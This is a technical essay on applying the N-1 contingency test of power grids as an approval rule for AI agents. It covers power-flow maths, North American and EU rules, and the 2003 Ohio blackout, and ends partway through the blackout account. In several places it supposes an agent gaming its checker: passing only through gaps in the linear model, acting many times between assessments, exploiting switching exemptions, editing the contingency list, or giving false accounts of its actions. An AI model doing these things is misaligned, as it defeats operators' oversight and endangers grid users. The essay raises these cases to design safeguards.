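# Contingency-based approval rules for AI agents that operate critical infrastructure

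## The single-failure rule and how it is calculated

The N-1 criterion is the basic security rule of electricity transmission. System operators, the organisations that run high-voltage grids, keep the network able to lose any one line, transformer or generator and stay within its limits. N stands for all the equipment in service, and N-1 for the same equipment with one piece missing. Engineers call the unexpected loss of a piece a contingency. Operators use computers to test the grid against the rule many times a day. Before opening a switch or lowering a power station's output, they can also simulate the change, then simulate each contingency on top of it, and look for overloads.

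The same test might also be used to decide what an AI agent, meaning an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through tools or control signals, is allowed to do. Such systems can already operate the software involved. In *GridMind* (2025), a language-model agent runs a full N-1 analysis on a standard 118-bus test grid. The test is attractive as an approval rule for power grids, and perhaps for other critical infrastructure, because its result depends only on the state of the system after an action, so nobody has to understand how the agent chose that action. However, the result can be no better than the calculation behind it.

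### Why one loss can become many

A transmission grid is a mesh of lines that meet at buses, the nodes where generators feed power in and customers or local networks draw it out. Nobody routes power through this mesh. It divides over every available path from source to load, in inverse proportion to the impedance of each path, which is its opposition to alternating current. Devices that steer the flow exist, but they cost too much for general use, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Operators mostly influence the flows indirectly, by changing how much each generator produces. Cross-border flows can therefore differ widely from the trades on paper, which is nothing unusual in a densely meshed network, as UCTE's *Final Report System Disturbance on 4 November 2006* points out. (UCTE was the association of continental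 Europe's system operators.)

A three-bus network is enough to show the effect. Three identical lines join the buses in a triangle, and each can carry 100 megawatts (MW). Customers at bus 3 draw 150 MW. A local generator at bus 3 supplies 60 MW, and the other 90 MW comes from bus 1, which represents the connection to a larger grid and can supply any shortfall at bus 3. Bus 2 has neither load nor generation. Power from bus 1 reaches bus 3 directly along line 1-3 or indirectly through bus 2. The indirect path has twice the impedance, so the direct line carries two thirds of the power, 60 MW, and the indirect path carries 30 MW.

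Lines have limits because current heats the metal. A hot conductor stretches and sags, and if it comes too close to a tree, current jumps to the tree. Protective relays then disconnect the line. Most lines have two ratings, one for normal conditions and a higher one for emergencies. Voltage also has to stay within a band, since low voltage can cause further drops until it collapses. Generators have to keep turning in step with one another.

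When a line fails, its power moves at once to the remaining paths. If one of these was already close to its limit, it overheats or its relay trips, and its load moves to the even fewer paths left. This process, called a cascade, can spread faster than any person can respond, because some stability problems develop within a few cycles of the alternating current, each a sixtieth of a second in North America. Operators therefore do most of their work to prevent cascades before the first failure.

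### The rule itself

Under the N-1 criterion in UCTE's operating handbook, any probable single event that takes equipment out of service "should not endanger the security of interconnected operation", meaning it must not set off a cascade or cut off a significant amount of consumption. The equipment still running has to absorb the shifted load and the changes in generation and voltage. The handbook allowed an operator to accept the loss of some customers in its own area, as long as the amount was predictable, locally limited and compatible with secure operation.

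Under the North American version of the rule, as the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force described it, currents and voltages should generally stay within their emergency ratings, and the system within its stability limits, after the worst single contingency. A computer can check the rule in this form. Operators normally run a contingency analysis that checks whether the first failure would leave anything overloaded that could cause a second. If it would not, they infer that there would be no cascade, without simulating one.

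UCTE defines a single failure as one event, which can remove several pieces of equipment. For example, one lightning strike can disable two circuits that share a row of towers. For that reason, or to protect a big city, operators in a few areas prepare for two simultaneous losses (N-2). No operator does this for every pair in a large grid, because the number of combinations grows too quickly. A test grid that researchers often use, with 2,869 buses, has 3,579 single outages that leave the network in one piece. These form about 6.4 million pairs and 7.6 billion triples. Operators therefore choose which failures to put on the contingency list, the set they test, and any others go unexamined.

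### From measurements to a list of violations

The calculation begins with substation readings of power flows, voltages, and switch positions (open or closed). These readings are noisy and incomplete, and some are wrong. Software called a state estimator combines them into one consistent estimate of the grid's state. *State Estimation and Contingency Analysis* (2022), a set of lecture slides from Texas A&M University, describes the steps. The software first checks whether the measurements are enough to determine the state (observability analysis), screens out bad data, and then solves for the voltage and phase angle at every bus. The phase angle is the timing of the alternating voltage at one bus relative to another. The software can then calculate all the power flows from the voltages and angles.

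In its classic form the estimator is a weighted least-squares fit. If $z_i$ is a reading, $h_i(x)$ the value that this meter would show in state $x$, and $\sigma_i$ the typical error of the meter, the software looks for the $x$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \frac{(z_i - h_i(x))^2}{\sigma_i^2}.$$

Suppose equally accurate meters in the triangle read 61 MW on line 1-3, 28 MW on line 1-2 and 30 MW on line 2-3. These readings can't all be exact, because the power entering bus 2 must equal the power leaving it, and the direct line must carry twice as much as the detour. The best fit is 60, 30 and 30 MW. If the first meter had read 6 MW instead of 61, no possible state of the network would have been close to all three readings. The software detects a broken meter by finding a mismatch that large. An open switch that the model shows as closed can do more harm, because the software then fits good measurements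 to the wrong network.

Contingency analysis starts from the estimated state. The software takes the first failure on the contingency list, removes that piece of equipment from the model, recomputes the flows and voltages, and records every limit violation. Then it returns to the starting state and takes the next failure. PowerWorld's *Running the Contingency Analysis*, the documentation for a widely used commercial simulator, describes this reset and an option to keep a post-failure state as the new starting point. The cases are independent, so many processors can share the work. North American operators must repeat the assessment at least every 30 minutes, according to a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory overview of control-room tools, and large operators go through thousands of cases every few minutes.

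Thermal and voltage limits are easy to compare with the result of each case. Stability is harder to check, because a power-flow calculation gives the steady state in which the grid would settle after a failure but doesn't show whether the grid would reach it. Operators usually study stability separately and convert the result into a maximum transfer over a group of lines, which the routine analysis can treat like any other limit. The alternative is to test stability case by case, as *High-performance computing enabled contingency analysis for modern power networks* (2025) did for 57,122 single and double outages. A case counted as secure if the power-flow optimisation found a solution, the grid stayed connected, and every eigenvalue of the linearised system had a negative real part, which means that small oscillations die out. About 90% passed. The run took about five hours on a computing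 cluster, but operators might need an answer in 15 minutes. More processors would shorten the run almost in proportion, so the obstacle is mainly cost. The eigenvalue test covers only small disturbances, so a grid that passes it can still lose synchronism after a large one.

### The linear power flow

Exact flows come from the alternating-current (AC) power-flow equations. For each bus $i$, with voltage $v_i$, phase angle $\theta_i$, and line properties $G_{ij}$ (conductance) and $B_{ij}$ (susceptance), they are

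$$P_i = \sum_j v_i v_j \,(G_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij} + B_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij}), \qquad Q_i = \sum_j v_i v_j \,(G_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij} - B_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij}),$$

where $\theta_{ij} = \theta_i - \theta_j$. $P_i$ is real power, the kind that does work. $Q_i$ is reactive power, which builds up the electric and magnetic fields in equipment and holds up the voltage. The equations have no direct solution. Software starts from a guess, replaces the equations by straight-line approximations around it, solves those, and repeats from the improved guess. This is the Newton-Raphson method, still the standard for accurate work according to Hunkemöller, Westerbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank corrections to a shared reference Jacobian*.

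For speed, operators and researchers often use a linear version, which they call DC power flow although it has nothing to do with direct current. It rests on three assumptions: lines lose no energy, angle differences are small enough to replace the sine of an angle by the angle itself, and every voltage sits at its set point. The reactive equation then drops out, and Ronellenfitsch, Manik and colleagues (2016), in *Dual theory of transmission line outages*, write the flow on a line $\ell$ from bus $m$ to bus $n$ as

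$$F_\ell = \frac{\theta_m - \theta_n}{x_\ell},$$

with $x_\ell$ the reactance of the line, the main part of its impedance. Adding up the flows at every bus gives $P = B\theta$, where $P$ lists the net power entering at each bus and the matrix $B$ describes the network. Take $x_\ell = 1$ for each line of the triangle and set the angle at bus 3 to zero. At bus 1 the equation reads $2\theta_1 - \theta_2 = 90$ and at bus 2 it reads $2\theta_2 - \theta_1 = 0$. So $\theta_1 = 60$ and $\theta_2 = 30$, and the flows come out as 60 MW on line 1-3 and 30 MW on each of the others.

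Because the model is linear, an engineer can calculate once how each line responds to a transfer of power and reuse the result. Power transfer distribution factors (PTDFs) give the change in flow on a line for each megawatt that enters at a given bus. In matrix form, $F = \mathrm{PTDF}\cdot P$. If bus 1 sends one more megawatt to bus 3, the direct line carries 2/3 of it and the detour carries 1/3. These factors depend on the network's layout and its lines' reactance. *Interface Networks for Failure Localization in Power Systems* (2022) stresses that they do not change with generator output or line capacity.

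Line outage distribution factors (LODFs) do the same for failures. If line $\ell$ carries $F_\ell$ and fails, the flow on another line $k$ becomes

$$F_k^{(\ell)} = F_k + \mathrm{LODF}_{k\ell}\,F_\ell, \qquad \mathrm{LODF}_{k\ell} = \frac{\varphi_{k\ell}}{1-\varphi_{\ell\ell}}.$$

Here $\varphi_{k\ell}$ is the share of a transfer between the two ends of line $\ell$ that flows over line $k$. One can derive the fraction with line $\ell$ still in place by adding an imaginary transfer $T$ between its ends, chosen so that the line carries exactly $T$ and exchanges nothing with the rest of the grid. That requires $F_\ell + \varphi_{\ell\ell}T = T$, so $T = F_\ell/(1-\varphi_{\ell\ell})$, and line $k$ picks up $\varphi_{k\ell}T$. For line 1-3 in the triangle, $T = 60/(1-2/3) = 180$ MW. The detour picks up a third of this, 60 MW, so its flow rises from 30 to 90 MW.

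The factor equals 1 here because the failed line's power has only one other path. In a real mesh, that power spreads over many lines, and the flow on a given line can rise, fall or reverse. *Fast Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow through Low-Impact and Redundancy Screening* (2019) uses the same formula with several factors per line for cases where several lines fail together. The formula cannot be used when $\varphi_{\ell\ell} = 1$, because line $\ell$ is then the only link between two parts of the grid and losing it splits the network.

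### An action that passes the ordinary check and fails N-1

With the local generator at 60 MW, the triangle is secure. If any one line fails, the remaining path carries 90 MW. If the local generator fails, bus 1 has to send the full 150 MW, with 100 MW on line 1-3, exactly its limit, and 50 MW on the detour.

Now someone proposes to cut the local generator from 60 to 30 MW, perhaps because power from bus 1 is cheaper. Bus 1 then sends 120 MW, of which 80 MW takes the direct line and 40 MW the detour. Both flows are within limits, so the resulting state would pass a check. But if line 1-3 failed, the detour would have to carry $40 + 80 = 120$ MW, and its lines have a limit of 100 MW.

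| Local generator | Sent from bus 1 | Line 1-3 | Path over bus 2 | Path over bus 2 after losing line 1-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 MW | 90 MW | 60 MW | 30 MW | 90 MW |
| 50 MW | 100 MW | 67 MW | 33 MW | 100 MW |
| 30 MW | 120 MW | 80 MW | 40 MW | 120 MW (over the limit) |

Under the single-failure rule, the generator's output can be cut to 50 MW but no lower. No meter would show this limit in the present state, because at 49 MW every line still has almost a third of its capacity free. An agent that learned from experience which actions cause overloads would see the cut to 30 MW cause none on any day when line 1-3 stayed in service.

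### What the linear model leaves out

The linear model's largest omission is voltage. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power roughly in proportion to the square of its current. When the triangle loses line 1-3 with the generator at 60 MW, that absorption triples from $60^2 + 30^2 + 30^2 = 5{,}400$ to $90^2 + 90^2 = 16{,}200$ in arbitrary units, yet the linear model classifies the case as secure. Reactive power does not travel far over loaded lines, so something near bus 3 has to supply it, or the voltage there drops. The linear model cannot show this drop because it assumes every voltage is constant.

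*Voltage-Sensitive Distribution Factors for Contingency Analysis and Topology Optimization* (Titz, Witthaut and colleagues, 2025) describes a small test grid in which the switch joining two halves of a substation is opened, a common way to redirect flows. The full AC calculation shows the voltage on one half falling from 225 to 198 kilovolts, a loss of 12%. The paper's improved linear method, which keeps voltage as a variable, predicts 201 kilovolts, while the DC model would have left it at 225. Titz and colleagues, some of whom work for the system operators TenneT and Elia, conclude that the DC model becomes unreliable once voltage and stability limits start to matter, which is when an operator most needs the answer.

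An action that looks good in the linear model may have no feasible AC solution. *Modeling to Generate Alternatives for Robustness* (2025) reports such cases in its study of the common practice of choosing a grid layout with the linear model and then refining the result with an AC calculation.

The linear model is still used because it is fast. On the 2,869-bus grid, Titz and colleagues timed a conventional AC solver at 66 fully converged power flows per second on one processor core. At that speed, a pass through all 3,579 outages takes about 54 seconds. Their improved linear method handles 1.5 million cases per second on a graphics processor and finishes the same pass in under three milliseconds. They had earlier reached billions of cases per second with the plain DC model. The comparison overstates the advantage of the linear methods because they ran on a graphics processor, while the AC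 solver ran on a single core. Hunkemöller and colleagues have since run the full AC calculation for the same grid on graphics processors, at speeds that compete with 80 conventional cores. A 54-second pass would often be fast enough to check one proposed action, but speed matters when software searches through thousands of candidate actions and each needs its own pass through the outages.

*A Spectral Representation of Power Systems* (2021) describes a common compromise, which is to screen all contingencies with the linear model and then run AC power flow on the few that look worst. This works well for overloaded lines, but a failure whose only effect is low voltage may never reach the second stage, because the linear result doesn't show the problem. A person or program that is good at finding actions that pass the test may find ones that pass only because of this gap. An approval rule for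 an AI agent should therefore require the AC calculation for every contingency on the list wherever time allows.

### Preventive and corrective security

So far the triangle has had to withstand a failure without anyone intervening. Engineers call this preventive security. The operator chooses, in advance, one set of generator outputs that works for the intact network and for every post-failure network. Corrective security lets the operator act after the failure, as long as the equipment can tolerate the overload until then.

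Suppose each line can carry 125 MW for 15 minutes, and the local generator can add 20 MW in that time. With the generator at 30 MW, the failure of line 1-3 still puts 120 MW on the detour, but this is now within the 15-minute limit. Before the 15 minutes are up, the generator rises to 50 MW and bus 1 sends only 100 MW, which is the detour's normal limit. The cut to 30 MW therefore passes the corrective test, although it failed the preventive one.

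Both versions fit into an optimisation problem, the security-constrained optimal power flow. It asks for the cheapest set of generator outputs that also survives every contingency on the list. Giraud (2023), in *Constraint-Driven Deep Learning for N-k Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow*, a master's thesis, states the preventive version with the linear model. In slightly adapted notation, with $a_n$ the cost per megawatt of generator $n$, $P_G$ the generator outputs, $P_D$ the demand, and $\mathcal{C}$ the contingency list including the intact network as case $c = 0$, the problem is

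$$\min_{P_G} \; \sum_n a_n P_{G,n}$$

subject to

$$B_c\,\theta_c = P_G - P_D \qquad \text{for all } c \in \mathcal{C},$$

$$-F_\ell^{\max} \le \frac{\theta_{i,c}-\theta_{j,c}}{x_\ell} \le F_\ell^{\max} \qquad \text{for all } c \in \mathcal{C} \text{ and every line } \ell = (i,j) \text{ still in service},$$

$$P_{G,n}^{\min} \le P_{G,n} \le P_{G,n}^{\max} \qquad \text{for all } n.$$

The outputs $P_G$ carry no index $c$, and this is what makes the problem preventive. In the corrective version each contingency gets its own outputs $P_G^{c}$, which have to meet the normal line limits. Two further conditions tie them to the outputs before the failure:

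$$|P_{G,n}^{c} - P_{G,n}^{0}| \le R_n, \qquad |F_\ell^{c}(P_G^{0})| \le F_\ell^{\text{short}}.$$

$R_n$ is how much generator $n$ can change its output in the time allowed. Under the last condition, the flows must stay within the short-time ratings right after the failure, while the generators are still at their old settings.

If power from bus 1 is cheaper than local power, the best amount to import across the triangle depends on how contingencies are treated. Ignoring contingencies, it is best to switch the local generator off and import all 150 MW, which loads the direct line to exactly 100 MW. Preventive security allows 100 MW from bus 1. Corrective security allows 120 MW, because the lines can bear at most 125 MW at first and the local generator can then take 20 MW off them. The extra 20 MW of cheaper power saves money every hour, which is why operators like corrective measures.

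The 120 MW are safe only if the generator is available when the line fails, someone or something notices in time, and the order to raise output gets through. A preventive plan depends on none of these. The difference is larger with an AI agent, because approval of its first action may assume that the same agent will carry out a second action later. If the rule must also guard against a fault in the agent, someone or something else has to take the corrective step.

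Checking a set of outputs is also much easier than optimising them, because the proposer has already done the search and the checker only has to insert the numbers and see whether the inequalities hold. Giraud trained a neural network to propose outputs directly and found that it was fast, with costs close to the optimum. But the network cannot guarantee that flows after a failure stay within limits, so Giraud calls for a separate check where security against particular contingencies matters.

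### After the first loss

If line 1-3 fails in the secure triangle while the generator is at 60 MW, the detour carries 90 MW and nothing is overloaded, as the rule requires. But the network is no longer N-1 secure. If the local generator then failed, the detour would have to carry 150 MW, and its limit is 100 MW, or 125 MW for 15 minutes. If either remaining line failed instead, bus 3 would be cut off with 60 MW of generation for 150 MW of demand. UCTE's definition might allow the loss of bus 3 as a predictable, local loss of customers, but it would not allow a plan that leaves the overload to chance.

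Operators therefore have to run the whole list again from the new state and adjust. Raising the local generator's output, which was the right response to an overload in the corrective example, does not help here because the failure to prepare for is the loss of that generator. The operator can try to put line 1-3 back into service. If that fails, the operator has to either disconnect 50 MW of customers in advance or arm an automatic device that disconnects them the moment the generator trips. At the time of the 2003 blackout, North American operating policy gave operators at most 30 minutes to return to a state that could withstand the next-worst contingency. The rule does not cover a second, unrelated failure within those minutes.

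Any approval an operator gave before the failure is also out of date. The cut to 30 MW was acceptable under corrective security a few minutes earlier, but making it now would immediately push 120 MW through the detour, even without another failure.

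## How the rule is enforced in North America and Europe

System operators in North America and the European Union must by law run the N-1 test. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit organisation, writes the North American standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. The standards were voluntary until the 2003 blackout led Congress to make them mandatory, and FERC (2007) approved the first 83 in March 2007. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), also called the System Operation Guideline, sets the corresponding requirement in the EU. ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, recommended a revision in its *Amended SO Regulation* (2025), but the existing regulation was still in force in July 2026.

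Both sets of rules are written for organisations with human operators. An approval rule for an AI agent could still borrow their written contingency lists, fixed limits, deadlines, named responsible bodies, and evidence that auditors can inspect.

### Who has to run the test

In North America, the daily work of enforcement falls to transmission operators, each of which runs part of the grid. A reliability coordinator oversees several of these operators and writes the method for determining whether a limit has been breached. NERC's *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001-6) requires operators to use that method and, where two values for a limit differ, to respect the stricter one. Power stations and local distribution companies must follow the transmission operator's instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. An AI agent that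 controlled a power station would need the same duty, with the same exceptions.

In Europe, each system operator is responsible for its own area. Regional coordination centres, formerly regional security coordinators, run a joint analysis for several countries and recommend remedial actions. The operator can refuse a recommendation but must explain why. Unlike these centres, the checker of an AI agent would need the power to veto actions.

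### What goes on the list

NERC has separate lists of failures for planning and for operation. Every year, planners assess whether the grid they expect in the coming years would withstand a range of failures. NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, or TPL-001-5.1, contains a table of these failures in categories from P0 to P7. In every category, the grid must remain stable, without a cascade, and equipment must stay within its ratings. From P1 onwards, customers may lose power if the failure takes out the equipment that supplied them. The categories differ mainly in whether planners may also rely on disconnecting other customers to protect the rest of the grid.

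| Category | What fails | Disconnect other customers, above 300 kV? | At 300 kV or below? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P0 | Nothing | No | No |
| P1 | One generator, circuit, transformer, shunt device or pole of a direct-current link | No, with a narrow exception | No, with a narrow exception |
| P2 | A line section opens without a fault | No, with a narrow exception | No, with a narrow exception |
| P2 | A fault on a substation bus or inside a circuit breaker | No | Yes |
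| P3 | A generator, then, after adjustments, one more item from the P1 list | No, with a narrow exception | No, with a narrow exception |
| P4 | A fault, and a breaker that sticks | No | Yes |
| P5 | A fault, and a protection component that has no backup | No | Yes |
| P6 | Two single losses, neither a generator, with adjustments in between | Yes | Yes |
| P7 | Two circuits on the same towers, or both poles of a direct-current link | Yes | Yes |

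The narrow exception lets planners in the United States disconnect at most 75 MW, after an open consultation with those affected. In P2 and P4, planners may disconnect customers at any voltage if the faulty breaker joins two buses.

If the simulated grid fails in one of these categories, the planner must write a corrective action plan, for instance to build a line or install an automatic scheme. Planners had until July 2025 to write their plans for the protection failures in P5, according to *TPL-001-5.1* (2024), a presentation by Texas RE, one of the regional bodies that enforce the standards.

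The standard also lists extreme events, such as the loss of a whole substation, the loss of a large gas pipeline, the shutdown of nuclear plants that share a design problem, and a successful cyber attack. Planners have to study the worst of these. If a study shows that an event would cause a cascade, they have to evaluate ways to make it less likely or less harmful, but they don't have to adopt any. A fault that made an AI agent send wrong commands to several substations at once would probably count as an extreme event.

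The list for daily operation is shorter. NERC's *System Operating Limits Methodology for the Operations Horizon* (FAC-011-4, in force since April 2024) requires each reliability coordinator to include the loss of any single generator, circuit, transformer, shunt device (which supplies or absorbs reactive power) or pole of a direct-current link. The coordinator may add other single or multiple failures, but the test for these is weaker because they may push equipment beyond its ratings, as long as they don't lead to instability, a cascade or an uncontrolled split of the grid.

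The European Commission distinguishes three classes of contingency:

- An *ordinary* contingency is the loss of a single branch, such as a line or transformer, or a single injection, such as a generator.
- An *exceptional* contingency is several simultaneous losses with a common cause, such as two circuits hit by one lightning strike.
- An *out-of-range* contingency is several simultaneous losses without a common cause, or a loss of generation larger than the one for which operators size their reserves.

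Operators must always include ordinary contingencies on the list. They must add an exceptional contingency if weather or operating conditions make it significantly more likely, or if it would have a high impact on their own or a neighbouring grid. They do not have to include out-of-range contingencies. The list also includes failures in neighbouring grids whose effect on the operator's own grid exceeds a set threshold, and operators must tell their neighbours which of these failures they have included.

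A European list can therefore change during the day. If a thunderstorm approaches and the operator adds the loss of two circuits on the same towers to the list, an action that passed that morning may no longer pass. An approval for an AI agent should record which version of the list it was based on and lapse when the list changes.

Operators have the most discretion in choosing which failures to test. North American coordinators decide which multiple failures to add, if any. Planners simulate only the failures they expect to be most severe in each category, but they must keep a written rationale for their choice. In Europe, the terms "significantly" and "high impact" leave room for judgement, though a common methodology, amended in May 2024 (ACER, 2024), limits it with a shared probability threshold. Some discretion is unavoidable, but an operator can make the test easier to pass by keeping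 the list of failures short. Neither an AI agent nor its developer should therefore be able to edit the list used to judge the agent's actions.

The existing contingency lists cover some of an agent's mistakes. If an agent wrongly opens one line, the flows change as they would if the line had failed, so a grid that meets the N-1 criterion can withstand the mistake. In Europe, several wrong commands with one cause would count as an exceptional contingency, and the operator would have to decide whether to include it on the list.

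### Limits before and after a failure

NERC calls the fixed limits system operating limits. They are all the equipment ratings, voltage limits and stability limits that operators use to judge the grid as it is and as it would be after a contingency, according to *System Operating Limits* (2023), a presentation by ReliabilityFirst, another regional enforcement body. An operator can therefore be in breach if a simulation shows that a contingency would push the grid past a limit, even while the grid is within its limits.

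NERC requires flows to stay within normal ratings before any failure. Operators may use the higher emergency ratings only if they can bring the flow back down within the time those ratings allow. After a single contingency from the minimum list, flows may rise to the applicable emergency rating. Operators may plan to disconnect customers by hand only after they have used every other adjustment.

When coordinators calculate stability limits, their method may let them count on Remedial Action Schemes, which automatically detect predefined grid conditions and respond to them. They must not count on the programmes that automatically disconnect customers when frequency or voltage falls too far. This keeps those programmes as a last resort for failures that nobody listed. An approval rule for an AI agent could likewise forbid approving an action on the grounds that emergency disconnection would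 contain the damage.

European operators classify their grid by similar limits. In the *normal* state, the grid is within its limits and would remain so after any contingency on the list, once the available remedial actions had taken effect. In the *alert* state, it is still within its limits, but at least one listed contingency would cause a violation that the remedial actions could not remove. In the *emergency* state, it is already outside at least one limit. Two further states cover a blackout and the restoration after it.

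These definitions allow corrective security. In the triangle network, the cut to 30 MW leaves the grid in the normal state as long as the local generator can raise its output in time after a failure. If the generator cannot, the same cut puts the grid in the alert state. The meter readings are the same in both cases, and only the remedial action that the operator has prepared differs.

The European Commission regulates remedial actions, which include changing transformer settings, reconnecting lines in a different layout, shifting generation from one power station to another and, as far as the rules allow, disconnecting customers. An operator who chooses one has to consider the risk that the action itself fails, for example that switching causes a short circuit. If the action affects neighbouring grids, the operator has to assess the effects together with the operators of those grids. An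 AI agent whose grid model covered only its own operator's grid could not make this assessment, and neither could a checker using the same model.

### How often, and how long a breach may last

Each North American transmission operator must ensure that a real-time assessment is done at least once every 30 minutes. The assessment evaluates the grid's present state and the states that would follow a contingency. ReliabilityFirst's *Documenting Real-time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020) describes it as a human assessment of the results from the state estimator and contingency analysis. If that is right, running the software without anyone reviewing the results does not count, and an AI agent could not fulfil the duty alone. However, the document is advice from a regional body, and NERC's own definition does not mention a human.

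If the assessment shows a breach of a limit, the operator has to start carrying out a prepared plan to end the breach. For most limits, NERC sets no deadline for completing the plan. If a simulated failure would push equipment past its rating and the operator hasn't resolved this within 30 minutes, the coordinator's rules require the problem to be reported.

The most serious limits do have a deadline. NERC calls them interconnection reliability operating limits, and breaching one could lead to instability, an uncontrolled split of the grid or cascading outages. The operator must end a breach within a maximum time, written $T_v$, that is specific to each limit. The reliability coordinator sets the criteria for $T_v$, and NERC's glossary caps it at 30 minutes.

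The time allowed to correct a breach runs from when the breach starts, whether or not anyone has noticed it. If a breach that only contingency analysis can reveal starts just after an assessment, an operator who assesses only as often as required may find it almost 30 minutes later, with no time left to correct it. Large operators avoid this by running the analysis every few minutes.

European operators must run contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes. After a failure, they must return the grid to the normal state "as soon as possible". There is no general deadline in minutes, but in practice the limit is how long equipment can tolerate an overload. Operators do not have to meet the N-1 criterion during switching sequences or while they prepare and activate remedial actions. They are also exempt where the consequences would stay local, unless their country decides otherwise.

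An AI agent could exploit the timing rules in both regions without breaking them. TOP-001-6 requires an assessment at least every 30 minutes, regardless of how many actions are taken in between, so an agent that acted once a minute could take 29 actions between two assessments. In Europe, an agent that switched equipment almost continuously could spend much of its time under the exemption for switching sequences. An approval rule therefore has to require a test of each action before it happens, and either require tests of the intermediate states of a switching sequence or limit how long they may last. Regular assessments are still necessary because demand and weather change the grid even when the agent does nothing.

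The tools can also fail. A European operator that loses its state estimator or its security analysis tools for more than 30 minutes is by definition in the emergency state, even if every flow is within limits. In North America, the operator must notify its coordinator and affected neighbours of an unplanned outage of 30 minutes or more, and must still perform the assessment. NERC has published guidance on how to do so without the usual software. Staff from FERC, NERC and the regional bodies later discussed such situations with nine operators and coordinators, and concluded that backup systems and duplicate data had prepared operators for limited failures, according to T&D World's *FERC, NERC, Regional Entity Staff Make Recommendations for Grid Operating Assessments*. The European definition suggests that an AI agent should lose its permission to act when its checker is down.

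### Audits and penalties

NERC and its regional bodies check compliance through audits, spot checks, investigations, complaints, and the organisations' own reports. NERC rates missing the assessment in one of a sampled day's 48 half-hour periods as a violation of the lowest severity, and missing it in four or more as severe. It always rates exceeding $T_v$ as severe.

Operators have to keep evidence of their assessments, such as dated computer logs, for a rolling 30 days. If they exceed $T_v$, they have to keep evidence of it for three years. Auditors may ask for other evidence covering the whole period since the last audit. Thirty days would be a short time to keep an AI agent's records, since investigators may need to reconstruct a pattern of approvals over months. The checker should keep the grid state, the contingency list and the result for every proposed action, including those it refused.

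The evidence also has to be true. In October 2025 the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power agreed to pay $350,000 for giving false information in an audit, a penalty that the legal news site Mondaq calls rare. An agent's own account of its actions would be weak evidence because it could also be false, so the log should come from the checker.

Large penalties followed a blackout on 8 September 2011 that cut power to more than five million people in Southern California, Arizona and Baja California for up to 12 hours. Utility Dive reported that the Imperial Irrigation District, a public utility in California, had broken 10 requirements of four standards. Its failures included not coordinating its operations planning with its neighbours. The utility agreed to a penalty of $12 million. According to FERC (2014), $3 million went to the US Treasury and NERC, and the utility had to spend the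 other $9 million on reliability measures beyond what the standards required. The reliability coordinator, which was supposed to monitor the whole region, agreed to pay $16 million in the last of six settlements, announced by FERC (2015).

European enforcement relies more on national regulators, who decide on penalties, and on published statistics. Each year the association of European system operators reports how often and how long each operator was in the alert or emergency state. It also counts the events in which a failure on the contingency list worsened the state of the grid, which can show that operators misjudged failures they had tested. A separate count of events in which an exceptional contingency worsened the state of the grid can help operators decide what to add to the list.

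The Californian utility settled almost three years after the blackout. A fine gives managers a reason to keep the test running, but it cannot stop a particular action. With an AI agent, the checker has to stop the action before the agent takes it.

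## Ohio, August 2003: the check was not running

The blackout that led Congress to make the North American standards mandatory began in northern Ohio on the afternoon of 14 August 2003. It cut off 61,800 MW of demand in eight US states and Ontario, an area with about 50 million people. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the US cost range from $4 billion to $10 billion. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found little unusual about the conditions. It was hot, but within the normal range, and demand was below the record. The grid stopped meeting the N-1 criterion an hour before the cascade, and the organisations that should have noticed did not.

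### Secure at 15:05

FirstEnergy, a utility company, operated the grid around Cleveland and Akron, and MISO, the reliability coordinator, was responsible for monitoring it. The area drew 6,715 MW that afternoon but had only about 3,000 MW of generation running, so it imported the rest. At 13:31, the protection system on Eastlake 5, a 597 MW generating unit, had shut the unit down while its operator was trying to raise its reactive power output to support the sagging voltage.

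To reconstruct how secure the grid was after this loss, the Task Force's investigators later built a model of the eastern North American grid with more than 43,000 buses and adjusted it until it matched readings at over 1,500 places. They simulated more than 800 contingencies for the moment just before 15:05, and none pushed a line or a voltage past its limit.

At 15:05:41 the 345-kilovolt line from Harding to Chamberlin tripped. The remaining lines were still within their normal ratings, but two contingencies that had passed the test a minute earlier now failed it. If the Hanna-Juniper line tripped, the Star-Juniper line would exceed its emergency rating. If the Perry nuclear plant tripped, two other lines would exceed theirs. The grid was in the same position as the triangle network with its generator cut to 30 MW. These overloads disappeared in a simulation with Eastlake 5 still running,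 so losing that generator had used up the margin that would have covered the loss of the Harding-Chamberlin line.

FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to make the grid secure again. It did nothing, because its operators did not know the line was out. MISO's staff found out that evening from a log of circuit-breaker operations.

### How the checks failed

MISO normally ran its state estimator, which gives contingency analysis its starting point, every five minutes. At about 12:15 the estimator's results stopped matching the measurements because the model still showed an Indiana line as in service after it had gone out. MISO had not yet linked that line's status to the model. An analyst switched off the estimator's automatic trigger while he looked for the problem. He corrected the line's status and had good results from both the estimator and the contingency analysis by 13:07, but he went to lunch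 without switching the trigger back on.

Someone noticed at about 14:40 and restored the trigger, but now the estimator could not find a solution. A second line, Stuart-Atlanta in southern Ohio, had touched a tree and tripped at 14:02. It belonged to a utility under a different coordinator, PJM, and MISO's model did not receive its status automatically either. At 15:09 an engineer suspected this line, but a MISO operator wrongly said it was in service. The engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to solve the model on that assumption before the operator called PJM to check. The contingency analysis worked again at 15:41, when staff ran it by hand, and was running automatically again by 16:04, two minutes before the cascade started.

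The loss of the Stuart-Atlanta line did not significantly affect flows or voltages in FirstEnergy's area. It mattered only because the model still showed the line as in service.

MISO had a second, simpler tool that tracked a few critical groups of lines. It got its outage data from a shared database that utilities did not have to update in real time, so it kept calculating as if Harding-Chamberlin were still in service. With correct data, it would have shown the threat to Star-Juniper as early as 15:10, according to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the report of a parallel investigation. That was 22 minutes before Hanna-Juniper tripped.

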